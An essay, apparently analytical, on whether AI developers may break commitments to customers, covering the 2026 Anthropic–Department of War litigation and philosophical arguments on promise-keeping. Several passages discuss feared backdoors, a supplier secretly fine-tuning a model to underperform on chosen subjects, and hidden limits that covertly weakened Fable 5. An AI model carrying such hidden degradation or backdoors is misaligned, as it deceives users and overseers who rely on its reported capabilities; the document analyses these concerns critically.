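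In the dispute with the Department of War, the customer wanted to change the terms. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August, sets out the history. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Department used dedicated models called Claude Gov. Anthropic's usage policy for this work allowed some uses that its commercial policy did not, and it permitted offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system would kill without a human making the decision. In July 2025, with those limits in place, the Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

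That autumn the two sides began discussing putting Claude on the Department's GenAI.mil platform. The Department told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI made things possible that existing law was not written to address. A supplier is well placed to judge its product's reliability, but the surveillance argument is about what the law ought to forbid, and Anthropic has no special authority on that question. Amodei also offered several times to help the Department move to another supplier.

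On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The supply chain risk label allows the Department to shut a company out of sensitive systems because of the danger of sabotage. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, which he accused of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

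The two sides had not yet agreed on terms for the new platform, and either could reject the other's. For the work already under way, Anthropic was asking the Department to keep to limits it had accepted. Anthropic did not override a commitment in either case. It did cite its safety mission, but as a reason to keep the existing terms, telling the court that dropping the limits would erode the purpose for which it was founded.

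The Department had a reasonable case for buying elsewhere. An elected government answers for how its armed forces use lawful tools, and a commander may not want to depend on a supplier whose contract forbids something the law allows. Lin accepted that the Department could choose any AI supplier, but she objected to the punishment, which went far beyond switching suppliers.

### Whether a supplier could disable a model during an operation

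To justify the designation, the Department needed to identify a danger to its systems. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, described one in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" the model or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations." He also warned of hidden biases, backdoors (secret ways into a system) and a model that might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

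Anthropic answered that its role ends when it hands over the model. Once Claude Gov is running on the Department's systems, the company cannot access it, change it, shut it down or see what anyone asks it. The model doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic cannot update it like ordinary software, because a new version has to replace the old one completely and the Department and its cloud providers test each version before use. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. The government offered no evidence against any of this, and the district court noted that the government had backed away from the claim about backdoors.

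The government's lawyers also argued more generally, at a hearing covered in NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), that AI models are so large and opaque that the Department cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. This is a fair description of the technology, but it applies to every supplier's models. Lin concluded that the only remaining argument specific to Anthropic was the Department's claim that it could not trust the company, and that this claim rested mainly on the company's public criticism.

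Michael had two other pieces of evidence. He said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. A commander under fire would have good reason to dislike that arrangement, but Anthropic could neither see nor stop what the Department was doing with Claude, so the limit depended on the Department honouring it. Michael also reported that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei had told the Department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

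The hidden limits in Fable 5, which came to light three months after Michael's memo, make part of his worry more credible. They secretly weakened the model on a chosen subject, which is close to what he feared. Anthropic runs Fable 5 itself or through its cloud partners, so it could have software alter prompts or steer the model during use. It has no such access to Claude Gov after delivery, but a supplier could in principle fine-tune a model to do badly on a few subjects before delivering it, and the Department's tests might miss a narrow enough fault. Nothing in Lin's order suggests that Anthropic did this, and the company had been open about its two limits throughout.

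### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company brought two cases. In California, Lin blocked the first designation provisionally in March and permanently in August. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a proper hearing. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk, which is the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system.

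The second designation was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and that case went straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority relied on the Act's wording, which is broader than the first law's and covers manipulation by "any person". It also held that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy, had prompted the designation.

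*D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, describes two pieces of evidence against the company. Researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it declined to answer, and Anthropic had called a possible operation a breach of its terms. The Department of War feared that people might die if Claude refused to cooperate during active operations. The majority found this fear reasonable and held that the risk need not involve malice, but the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law required malice.

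The refusals look like weak evidence about military use. They seem to be the ones Lin describes at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. By that reasoning, almost any AI supplier could count as a risk once it insists on a limit the Department dislikes.

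Whether a model fails because of a published limit or a hidden fault matters a great deal in judging the supplier, though perhaps little to a commander. The Department knew about the two limits when it bought Claude and could use something else for those tasks, but it could not plan around a fault it didn't know about.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now the Department can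 exclude Anthropic from its contracts, while Lin's injunction still blocks the wider ban on doing business with the company.

### The withdrawal of 12 June

Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after launching them. *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a page where the software vendor Bike4Mind archives the system card, records that the suspension followed a US government export-control directive and that Anthropic said it was working to restore access. Anthropic posted a notice of the suspension on its launch announcement. Fable 5 was available again by September, when Anthropic began offering zero data retention for it.

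A bank that had moved its software to Fable 5 in those three days would have suffered the same disruption whether Anthropic withdrew the model by choice or because the law required it. But the bank would have much less reason to feel betrayed by a legally required withdrawal, because a company cannot promise to disobey the law, and commercial contracts commonly excuse a failure that the law compels.

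This excuse covers only what the order requires. Export controls usually restrict which people abroad, or which foreign nationals, may receive a technology. A developer under such an order might cut off all its customers because it cannot quickly tell which ones the order covers, or because doing so is simpler. To the extent that it had a choice, it owes customers a justification. It also still owes them prompt notice and a refund for anything they paid for and could not use.

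The directive also shows that a customer's access can depend on the government as well as the developer's conscience. Hegseth had threatened in February to make Anthropic supply Claude without its limits, and in June the government interrupted the supply altogether.

### Refusing, enforcing, leaving and secretly weakening

A developer that refuses a new contract on safety grounds does not break a promise, unless it had promised to renew the old one. The Department of War lost an arrangement it wanted, but Anthropic had never agreed to supply Claude for all lawful uses.

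A developer that enforces a limit in an existing contract is also keeping to the agreement, as long as it acts on real violations and tells the customer what it is doing. The difficulty is detecting violations. OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak defended his company's own agreement with the Department in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*. He wrote that both sides explicitly understood that OpenAI's models would not be used for domestic mass surveillance, and that OpenAI would build in its own safeguards. A commenter replied that with zero data retention, OpenAI might never learn that the Department had bypassed those safeguards. The commenter also quoted Jessica Tillipman, a government procurement expert, who notes that a contractor usually can't end a government contract just because the government has broken it. A developer that wants the right to stop providing its service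 therefore has to negotiate for it before signing.

Ending a service with notice is honest, but the notice has to be long enough to be useful. Hegseth allowed up to six months to replace Claude and required Anthropic to keep supplying it in the meantime. MeriTalk reports that the Department had completed about two-thirds of the move by June. If the Pentagon, with its resources, needs months to switch, 30 days is short notice for a bank that has built its software around one model.

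Secretly giving less than the customer paid for is the worst of these, because it takes away the customer's chance to respond. Suppose the developer in the earlier example suspects that a thief is using the bank's account to look for holes in payment software, and it quietly weakens the model's answers on security. The bank's own engineers, who use the same account to check their code, would get the weakened answers too and might release software with a hole that the full model would have caught. The developer could have stopped the thief just as well by suspending the account and calling the bank. Even if a warning might reach the thief, the developer could tell the bank's security staff. It would also need evidence about this particular account, which a filter that reacts to the subject of a request can't provide.

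## The argument that high stakes justify breaking a commitment

In the disputes of 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claimed that high stakes entitled it to break a contract. The best argument for such a claim comes from consequentialism, which judges acts by their results.

In the bank example, the developer has promised not to store the bank's prompts, and its security team now wants to store them to trace an attack on the payment system. Its argument for doing so has five premises:

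1. The harm at stake is catastrophic.
2. Breaking the commitment would lower the probability of that harm.
3. No act that the commitment permits would do as well.
4. The costs of breaking the commitment are smaller than the expected gain.
5. Of two acts, the one with the better expected result is right.

The expected result of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If all five premises are true, the developer is right to store the prompts, so a critic has to reject at least one of them.

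### Testing the premises

An attack that stopped payments across a country might be a catastrophe, but a theft from one bank would not be. The developer may not know which one it faces. A defender of the developer can argue that it doesn't need to know, because even a 1 in 100 chance of a national payments collapse is a serious expected harm.

The argument hardly needs the first premise. The fifth premise sets no minimum, so it justifies breaking a commitment to prevent any harm that outweighs the harm of breaking it. Alida Liberman (2020), in *Consequentialism and Promises*, describes an example by the philosopher W. D. Ross, in which keeping a promise creates 1,000 units of good for one person and breaking it creates 1,001 for another. The fifth premise justifies breaking the promise for the one extra unit. Ross thought common-sense morality demands a much larger difference. A defender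 can limit the argument to catastrophes, but has to justify that limit separately because the fifth premise gives no reason for one.

The second premise is hard to check. It could fail if the attackers switch to another company's model or if the stored prompts reveal nothing, and outsiders still lack the figures to test it for Anthropic's 30-day rule. Even if a tiny reduction in the probability is enough when the harm is vast, as a defender will say, the developer still needs evidence for that reduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) points out that expected value depends on justified estimates of probability, not on whatever numbers people assign, so a developer's sincere belief in a careless estimate does not show that its act is right.

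The third premise is probably the weakest in practice, because the developer has milder options. It could call the bank's security staff, suspend the account, or ask the bank to agree to two weeks of storage. Anthropic's 30-day rule also had a milder alternative, since eligible customers could store the text themselves. A defender could reply that the thief may work in the bank's security team, or that the attack may come tomorrow. Such cases are possible, but a large bank usually has someone else the developer could contact.

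Many philosophers reject the fifth premise because they think a promise creates a duty that does not depend on the consequences of keeping it. Consequentialists accept a similar premise, but they disagree about whether anyone should apply it case by case.

### An illustrative calculation

The fourth premise is arithmetic. In this illustration with invented numbers, the harm is 1,000,000 units, and the developer believes that storing the prompts would lower its probability by 1 in 10,000. The expected gain is 1,000,000 ÷ 10,000, or 100 units. Breaking the promise does 40 units of harm, which leaves a net expected gain of 60. The table shows how small changes to these numbers can reverse the result.

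| Assumption | Expected gain | Costs | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's estimates are correct | 100 | 40 | +60 |
| It overestimated the reduction fivefold (really 1 in 50,000) | 20 | 40 | −20 |
| It overestimated the reduction twofold and the true costs are half as high again | 50 | 60 | −10 |
| A call to the bank would achieve four-fifths of the gain at no cost | 20 beyond the call | 40 | −20 |

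The developer breaks even at a reduction of 1 in 25,000. The security team cannot reliably tell whether the reduction is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 50,000, because nobody has a record of thousands of similar attacks. In the last row, the team can go wrong even if it judges the danger correctly, by comparing storing the prompts with doing nothing instead of with the best thing it could do while keeping its word.

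A defender can fairly object that estimates go wrong in both directions. If the developer underestimated the reduction fivefold, the true gain is 500, and keeping the promise would be a bad mistake. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to keep a promise only if the errors tend to favour breaking it. There is evidence that people's estimates do tend to favour what suits them.

### When the harm has no upper limit

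The calculation can be written as a rule. If *p* is the reduction in probability, *H* the size of the harm and *C* the cost of breaking the promise, the developer should break it whenever

*p* × *H* > *C*, or equivalently *H* > *C* / *p*.

However small *p* is and however large *C* is, a large enough *H* satisfies this. With a reduction of one in a billion and costs of 40, the harm has to exceed 40 billion units. If the bank negotiates a penalty that raises the costs to 4,000, the threshold rises to 4 trillion. A developer that counts human extinction as a possible harm, including the loss of everyone who might have lived afterwards, can easily reach such figures. Ross made the general point against utilitarians, who judge acts by total welfare. In *Two Concepts of Rules*, the political philosopher John Rawls (1955) summarises Ross's point that, however valuable the practice of promising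 is, something must be more valuable, and one can imagine getting it by breaking a promise.

So no finite commitment is safe with a developer that reasons this way and sets no limit on its estimate of the harm. The bank learns from the promise only that the developer does not yet believe in a large enough danger to break it. The bank cannot see the estimates of *p* and *H*, and the developer can revise both at any time. Sincerity makes this worse, because no penalty is large enough to deter a company that thinks it is saving humanity, whereas a company that cares only about money will keep a promise if breaking it costs more than it earns.

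The argument also applies outside emergencies. Suppose the developer believes that the world is safer if careful companies build the most capable models. Training on the bank's prompts would slightly improve the developer's next model and so, by its own account, slightly lower the risk of catastrophe. If the catastrophe would be harmful enough, even that small reduction in risk would, under this argument, justify breaking the promise not to train on the prompts.

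Some philosophers have argued that promising could not exist among people who decide everything by results. Liberman explains that their reasons for keeping promises would be circular. Keeping a promise does more good than breaking it mainly because someone expects you to keep it, but that person has reason to expect this only if keeping it does more good. D. H. Hodgson used a strong version of this argument in 1967 to claim that utilitarianism defeats itself. Peter Singer replied that a society needs only a habit of keeping promises unless there is a clear and outweighing reason to break them. Because this habit is useful, people have a reason to maintain it and can base their expectations on it.

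Singer's reply works for most promises. A developer with this habit would keep the bank's text out of its logs on an ordinary day, and one that capped the harm in its calculations would do so on most other days too. But the habit doesn't protect the bank when the developer thinks it has a clear reason to break the promise, and a company whose business is preventing catastrophe may often think it does.

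### What a hasty calculation leaves out

The 40 units of cost in the example might include damages, legal fees and the risk that the stored text leaks, but they do not include the effects of what other people do when they learn of the breach.

Some customers would leave, perhaps for a provider that monitors less, where the developer's security team would catch nothing. Others would stay but hide information, and might strip names from their prompts or split one task across several accounts. These habits would make innocent customers look more like attackers. Distrust can also spread well beyond the original act, as it did after the hidden limits in Fable 5.

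Rivals with the same mission but worse judgement may cite the first developer's breach to justify their own. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* that if general reasons justify an exception in one case, they justify it in all similar cases, so anyone who claims such an exception is proposing a new rule. Suppose four rivals break commitments on these grounds, each with an actual net result of −20 units. Together they lose 80 units, more than the 60 that the first developer gained.

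Other AI companies may not need to see one developer break a commitment before breaking their own. J. J. C. Smart's *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956) discusses people who are tempted to water their gardens secretly during a drought. Smart firmly defended judging acts one by one, but he concluded that if everyone reasoned as he did, nobody should water, because what is rational for one is rational for all. AI companies with similar missions are in much the same position.

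A defender might argue that one breach among millions of contracts would leave the practice of promising intact, just as, in Sidgwick's example, a single traveller does not endanger a bridge that a marching army might break. This is true of promising in general but much less true of trust in AI developers, since only a few companies build the most capable models and their customers and rivals watch them closely.

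Regulators and partners matter most for the safety mission. A developer asks governments to believe that a danger is real, or that it has tested a model properly. If governments know that the developer breaks its word when it thinks safety requires it, they have to wonder whether it would also exaggerate a danger for the same reason. An agreement among rivals to slow down would be worth little if each expected the others to abandon it once they decided the world would be safer with them in the lead.

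Lost trust can therefore raise the probability of the harm that the breach was meant to prevent. Suppose that storing the bank's prompts lowers the probability of a catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, but that the loss of trust raises it by 1 in 8,000 over the following years. If the catastrophe would cause 1,000,000 units of harm, storing the prompts prevents 100 units of expected harm and the loss of trust adds 125. If the harm is ten times larger, these figures become 1,000 and 1,250. Higher stakes then no longer strengthen the case for breaking the promise, because they multiply both amounts. The case depends instead on whether the reduction in probability is larger than the increase, and the increase is at least as hard to estimate as the reduction.

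Consequentialism can account for all of this. John Stuart Mill, in "What Utilitarianism Is", a chapter of his book *Utilitarianism*, wrote that nearly everything on which human happiness depends is supported by people's reliance on one another's word, and that anyone who weakens this reliance for a passing convenience acts like one of humanity's worst enemies. Smart agreed that a person who judges by results will normally treat the weakening of faith in promises as a decisive reason not to break one. But a security team working against a deadline can easily count the damages and forget the loss of trust.

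### Secret exceptions

Most of these harms arise only if people find out. Smart describes a man who promises a dying friend on a desert island to give the friend's fortune to a jockey club. After his rescue, he decides that a hospital could do more good with it. Nobody else knows of the promise, so breaking it doesn't weaken public trust, and Smart thinks that giving the money to the hospital would be the rational act. A developer could reason the same way about storing prompts without telling the bank.

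Sidgwick wrote that, for a utilitarian, it may be right to do something in comparative secrecy that would be wrong to do openly, and that the opinion that secrecy can make an act right should itself stay fairly secret. The philosopher Bernard Williams mocked this as "Government House utilitarianism", a morality for colonial governors who think the people they rule could not be trusted with it. *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), by Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, defends Sidgwick and argues that consequentialists have to accept that secrets can be justified, even if they disapprove of some of them.

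This seems logically right. If only results matter and a secret act has better results than an open one, the secrecy counts in its favour. But the developer's situation is very different from the desert island. The bank still exists and has lawyers. Engineers would have to build the storage, reviewers would have to read the text, and any of them might leave the company and reveal the secret. Suppose exposure would do 1,000 units of harm through lost trust. Any chance of exposure above 6% would then outweigh the example's net gain of 60, and the chance is probably higher than that when dozens of employees have to keep a secret for years.

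Even if a breach would stay perfectly secret, the bank has reason to distrust the developer's promise if it learns that the developer accepts secret exceptions in principle. This is true even if the developer has never made an exception. That is why Sidgwick wanted to hide the doctrine as well as the act. A company that publishes essays about its mission and hires people who share it would find the doctrine difficult to hide.

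Sidgwick allowed an exception only if the person making it believed that few others would imitate it. He thought a conscientious person could very rarely be sure that approving such a breach would do no harm overall. He also observed that when a group relaxes a moral rule for itself, it usually does so for its members' convenience rather than the good of the community.

### Following rules instead of case-by-case sums

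A consequentialist can therefore believe that results determine what is right and still advise the security team not to decide by calculating them. Brad Hooker, a leading defender of rule-based consequentialism, notes in *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* that very few consequentialists recommend calculating the expected value of every decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the reasons. People often lack the information, which can take more effort to gather than the decision is worth, and they make mistakes, especially when they are biased or in a hurry. A society might also lose the trust it depends on if everyone knew that others broke promises based on such calculations, though philosophers dispute this last point.

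On this view, the rule against breaking commitments is a tool for getting better results. Mill compared moral rules to the nautical almanac, a book of astronomical tables calculated in advance so that sailors don't have to work them out at sea. He accepted that even the rule against lying has exceptions, but thought that people should recognise them openly and, if possible, define their limits, so that they spread no further than necessary and damage trust as little as possible. For contracts, this favours exceptions that customers can read before they sign. Mill also replied to critics who said that utilitarians would always find reasons to excuse themselves. He wrote that every moral code with exceptions leaves room for self-deception. A developer with a different moral theory would therefore face the same temptation.

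Like a rule, a disposition to keep promises can lead someone to keep a promise even when breaking it would do more good. Liberman reports a case from the philosopher Alastair Norcross, in which John has promised his dying grandfather to return a stolen statue to an abandoned temple. On the way, a merchant offers him money for it, and selling it would do slightly more good. Norcross suggests that if John were able to break this promise, he would be less committed to keeping promises in general and might do less good over his life. Liberman doubts that this holds in every case. It seems plausible for a company, though, because once engineers have built a way around a customer's privacy settings, it is easier to bypass them again.

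Rawls goes further by separating the justification of a practice from the justification of an act within it. On his view, good results can justify the practice of promising, but a person who has made a promise has given up the right to argue that breaking it would be "best on the whole". A promise is useful to the bank because it settles in advance what the developer will do, and it would be useless if the developer could reopen the question whenever it liked.

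Rawls tests the idea on punishment. Framing an innocent man to stop a wave of crime may seem justified by its results, but Rawls asks readers to imagine the institution that would give officials this power, which he calls "telishment". He asks who would check the officials. Citizens would not know whether a convicted man was guilty, and they would wonder whether they might be next. The equivalent for the bank would be a contract that lets the developer secretly store prompts whenever it believes society would benefit. No bank would pay extra for that term, and a developer that acts as if the contract included it takes a power the bank would have refused to grant.

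Rawls still allows the defence that keeping the promise would have had extremely severe consequences, so a narrower form of the high-stakes argument remains possible. The developer has to show that its case falls within an exception that people generally understand promises to have, not just that breaking the commitment would do more good than harm.

Fiona Woollard (2022), in *Hooker's rule-consequentialism, disasters, demandingness, and arbitrary distinctions*, explains that for Hooker an act is wrong if it violates the code of rules that would produce the most expected well-being, with some priority for the worst off, if nearly everyone in each new generation absorbed it. That code would tell people to keep promises, but it would also explicitly tell them to break other rules when this is needed to prevent disaster. What counts as a disaster depends on the rule being broken, so preventing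 a harm can justify breaking a promise even when it would not justify seriously injuring someone.

The developer might claim that this exception is meant for catastrophic attacks. If storing the prompts were clearly necessary to stop one, Hooker's code would probably permit it. But it probably wouldn't permit storing them for a 1 in 10,000 reduction in the risk. Hooker judges a rule by what would happen if nearly everyone absorbed it, including reckless companies and frightened ones. If each of them could break promises for any slight reduction in the risk of disaster, promises would probably have little value.

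The exception for disasters has no exact threshold. Woollard discusses a puzzle by Leonard Kahn in which a demon will torture eight million Londoners unless John tells a lie. John should obviously lie. But if the number of victims is reduced one by one, it is hard to say when the disaster becomes a near-disaster, or why near-disasters should not count too. Woollard replies that a code with exact cut-offs would be very hard to learn, so some vagueness is a strength of the theory. That is a good answer for a moral code that people teach to children, but it is less reassuring for the bank, because the developer would decide the doubtful cases itself. Companies and their customers can also write down limits that would be too complicated for ordinary morality.

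### The charge of rule worship

Smart rejected this approach as "rule-worship". Suppose a rule gives the best result in 99% of cases, and you have worked out, with complete confidence in your impartiality, that this case is an exception. He argued that it would be superstitious to follow the rule anyway and allow avoidable misery. In his version of Mill's example, the almanac is right only 99% of the time and a navigator can calculate her position perfectly, so she would be foolish to trust the almanac over her own result.

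But Smart also says that she should stay with the almanac if she is likely enough to make a mistake. His objection therefore depends on how accurate the calculation is. Suppose that out of 10,000 cases, keeping the promise is better in 9,900 and breaking it is better in 100. The developer's calculation picks the better act 95% of the time, so it recommends breaking 95 of the 100 promises that should be broken and 495 of the 9,900 that should be kept. When it favours a breach, it is right in only 95 of 590 cases, or about 16%. A developer that keeps its promises in all 590 isn't worshipping a rule, because the rule is more reliable than the calculation. In this example, the calculation would have to be right more than 99% of the time to be more reliable than the rule.

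The defender's best reply is that some mistakes are larger than others. Suppose a developer that follows its calculation makes 95 justified breaches and 495 unjustified ones, and each unjustified breach loses 20 units. If each justified breach gains 60 units, the developer gains 5,700 and loses 9,900, so it should follow the rule of keeping its commitments. If each justified breach gains 600, the developer gains 57,000 and should follow the calculation, even though most of its breaches will be unjustified. This supports an exception for very large harms, as Hooker proposes, but not weighing every promise afresh. The developer also has to know that it is facing one of the large cases, and that estimate is the one most open to doubt.

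Smart objects to any such exception. If a system of rules includes "do whatever has the best results", the rules no longer constrain anything, because that rule will conflict with each of the others whenever breaking them would do more good. A disaster exception carries the same risk when a developer connects everything it does to preventing disaster. The exception needs limits that an outsider could apply, such as requiring that an attack already be under way and that evidence point to a particular account.

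If storing one day of the bank's prompts would certainly stop an attack that would kill thousands, and nothing else would, then Smart, Rawls and Hooker could all accept the breach. But a developer will rarely be that certain. Unlike Smart's navigator, who can check her calculation when she sights land, a developer that stores the prompts and sees no attack may never know whether it prevented one or broke its promise for nothing.

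## Why a promise or contract can bind when breaking it would do more good

Smart thought that the survivor in his desert island story should break his secret promise and give his dead friend's money to a hospital instead of the jockey club. But he admitted that he would almost certainly keep such a promise himself, and attributed this to his moral habits. Many philosophers think the habit is correct, because the survivor has an obligation to his friend that the hospital's greater need does not cancel. A developer that has promised not to store a bank's prompts may have a similar obligation to the bank.

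### Ross on what a promise adds

Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, observes that an ordinary person who keeps a promise thinks "much more of the past than of the future". He acts because he promised, and usually he needs no other reason. Ross calls promise-keeping a prima facie duty, which a person must carry out unless a more pressing duty conflicts with it. Other prima facie duties include making up for past wrongs, helping people and not injuring them.

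Someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose should miss the meeting if he can prevent a serious accident. A consequentialist would say this is because preventing the accident does more good, while Ross says it is because the duty to relieve distress is stronger in this case. The two views give different answers when keeping a promise and helping a stranger would do equal good. Ross would keep the promise without hesitation, but a consequentialist who counts only results has no reason to prefer keeping it.

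Consequentialists usually answer that the good on each side is never really equal, because keeping a promise strengthens trust and breaking one weakens it. Ross meets this with some algebra. Suppose that keeping a promise does 1,000 units of good directly and *x* units by strengthening trust, and that breaking it does *y* units of harm by weakening trust. Now let the direct good of breaking it be 1,000 + *x* + *y* + *z*. Then

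keeping = 1,000 + *x*

breaking = (1,000 + *x* + *y* + *z*) − *y* = 1,000 + *x* + *z*

Breaking the promise produces more good by *z*, however small *z* is. If *x* and *y* are both 20, for example, a direct good of 1,041 makes breaking it better by one unit, and the consequentialist has to recommend it. Ross thinks hardly anyone really regards promises this way. He also describes two men dying together alone, one of whom has made the other a promise. Breaking it could not affect general trust, but Ross denies that this would end the duty.

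He argues that a promise binds because it puts the person who makes it in a new relation to one other person. Under consequentialism, he says, other people count only as possible beneficiaries, when they may also be creditors, friends or people we have made promises to. The developer made a promise to the bank, so if it stores the bank's prompts to protect the public, the bank can complain that the developer used something that belonged to the bank.

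Ross thinks helping others takes priority over keeping a promise only when the good is very great and the promise comparatively trivial. A promise that protects the account details of millions of depositors is not trivial, though it might seem so compared with the collapse of a country's payment system. Ross also considers the duty not to harm people stricter than the duty to help them, and storing prompts could harm people because the prompts can leak. He thinks someone who rightly breaks a promise should still feel some compunction and make it up to the other person. By this standard, a developer that stores the bank's prompts in a real emergency owes the bank an explanation and compensation.

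Ross offers no formula for weighing duties. He says people can only study the situation and form a considered opinion, and that they always take a moral risk. This is uncomfortable for the bank, since the developer would be the one forming the opinion. Ross argues that consequentialists are no better off, because they have no formula either for comparing goods such as knowledge and pleasure.

Ross and Smart disagree more deeply about what counts as evidence. Ross holds that the duty to keep promises is self-evident on reflection, and concedes that he cannot prove it to anyone who disagrees. Smart refuses to rely on ordinary moral opinion because he thinks it is partly superstition and confusion. The bank doesn't need to settle this dispute. It presumably accepted the promise in the ordinary sense, as one that a slightly better use of its data would not cancel. If the developer knows this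 and privately holds Smart's view, it is letting the bank rely on a stronger promise than the developer intends to keep.

### Assurance and choice

The American philosopher Thomas Scanlon explains the duty to keep a promise by what the promise does for the person who receives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) sets out his Principle F, for fidelity, which closely fits the bank's case. The developer deliberately leads the bank to expect that it will not store the prompts. It knows that the bank wants this assurance, intends to provide it, and has good reason to think it has succeeded. Both sides know all of this. Under Principle F, the developer must then do as it said unless the bank consents to something else or there is a "special justification" for not doing so.

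On Scanlon's account, a greater benefit to society is not always such a justification, because he defends his principles by asking whether anyone could reasonably reject them. The bank could reasonably reject a principle that allowed storage whenever the developer expected a net benefit, since that principle would take away the assurance the bank wanted. It would be much harder for the bank to reasonably reject an exception for a case where storage was the only way to save thousands of lives.

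The jockey club promise is harder for Scanlon to explain, because the dead friend no longer expects anything and nobody is left to disappoint. Other philosophers avoid this problem by basing the duty on authority. H. L. A. Hart wrote that the person who receives a promise gains temporary authority over what the other will do, and David Owens argues that people often want this authority for its own sake. The friend used his authority to choose the jockey club, and the survivor cannot now ask him to change his mind. The developer can still ask the bank to let it store the prompts. If it stores them without asking, it takes back a decision it had given the bank.

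Critics also accuse Scanlon of arguing in a circle. The bank trusts the promise because the developer has a duty to keep it, but on his account the duty depends on the bank's trust. Encarnacion (2024), in *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, defends him against this charge but argues that his theory wrongly implies that some people cannot make binding promises. Suppose a developer has broken so many promises that no customer believes a new one. It no longer has good reason to think it has assured anyone, so by Principle F it would have no duty to keep its word. But a company should not be able to escape its obligations by becoming known for ignoring them.

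Charles Fried, a Harvard law professor, argued in *Contract as Promise* (1981) that contract law rests on promising. He described promising as a shared practice that exists only to give other people moral grounds to expect something. A person who uses the practice to win someone's trust and then breaks the promise abuses that trust. *Symposium—Contract as Promise at 30*, a collection of papers on the book, quotes his view that the parties are bound "because they have chosen to be", and that their duties come, as much as possible, from their own will rather than from outside standards of justice.

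A developer's safety mission is a standard of justice that it brings from outside the agreement, and the bank never agreed to it. The developer was free to refuse the bank's terms, and it gave up some of that freedom in return for the bank's business. But Fried also wrote, in a passage quoted in another of the symposium papers, that contract as promise has a place among legal and moral principles that is "neither exclusive nor necessarily dominant".

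### How much harm outweighs a promise

Few people believe that a promise should stand if keeping it would kill thousands. Threshold deontology is the view that duties such as promise-keeping hold until the harm of keeping them passes a very high threshold, after which preventing the harm takes priority. Below that threshold, doing more good is not a reason to break a promise.

The legal philosopher Larry Alexander objects that any such threshold is arbitrary. If it is 10,000 deaths, a developer must keep its promise when 9,999 people would die but may break it when one more would, although nothing else has changed. In *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, Hurd (2018) describes his worry that thresholds are alien to deontology and added only to escape devastating counterexamples. She answers that whether they are alien depends on how we understand a more basic issue in deontology. Cook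 defends the same view in a thesis, calling it "moderate deontology", and argues that common moral intuitions can locate the thresholds without arbitrariness.

Ross's view suggests a further answer. If keeping promises and preventing harm are both real duties, then a large enough harm will outweigh a promise, and the threshold is just the region where this happens. It may be blurred, like the line between a hill and a mountain. This mostly answers the objection in theory. But in practice, a blurred line favours whoever gets to apply it, and common intuitions are a poor guide to AI catastrophes, which nobody has experienced.

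The harm of keeping the promise has to pass the threshold, and that harm is only the extra risk that storage would have removed. An AI catastrophe could kill millions, but a developer can't count all of those deaths if the catastrophe would probably happen even with storage, or probably not happen even without it. Suppose the catastrophe would kill 100 million people and storing the bank's prompts would lower its probability by one in a million. The expected harm of keeping the promise is then 100 deaths, far below a threshold of 10,000.

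The result changes if storage lowers the probability by 1 in 10,000, because the expected harm is then exactly 10,000 deaths. A developer that also counts everyone who might live in future centuries could pass the threshold with almost any reduction in probability. A threshold on expected harm therefore doesn't protect the bank much better than consequentialism does.

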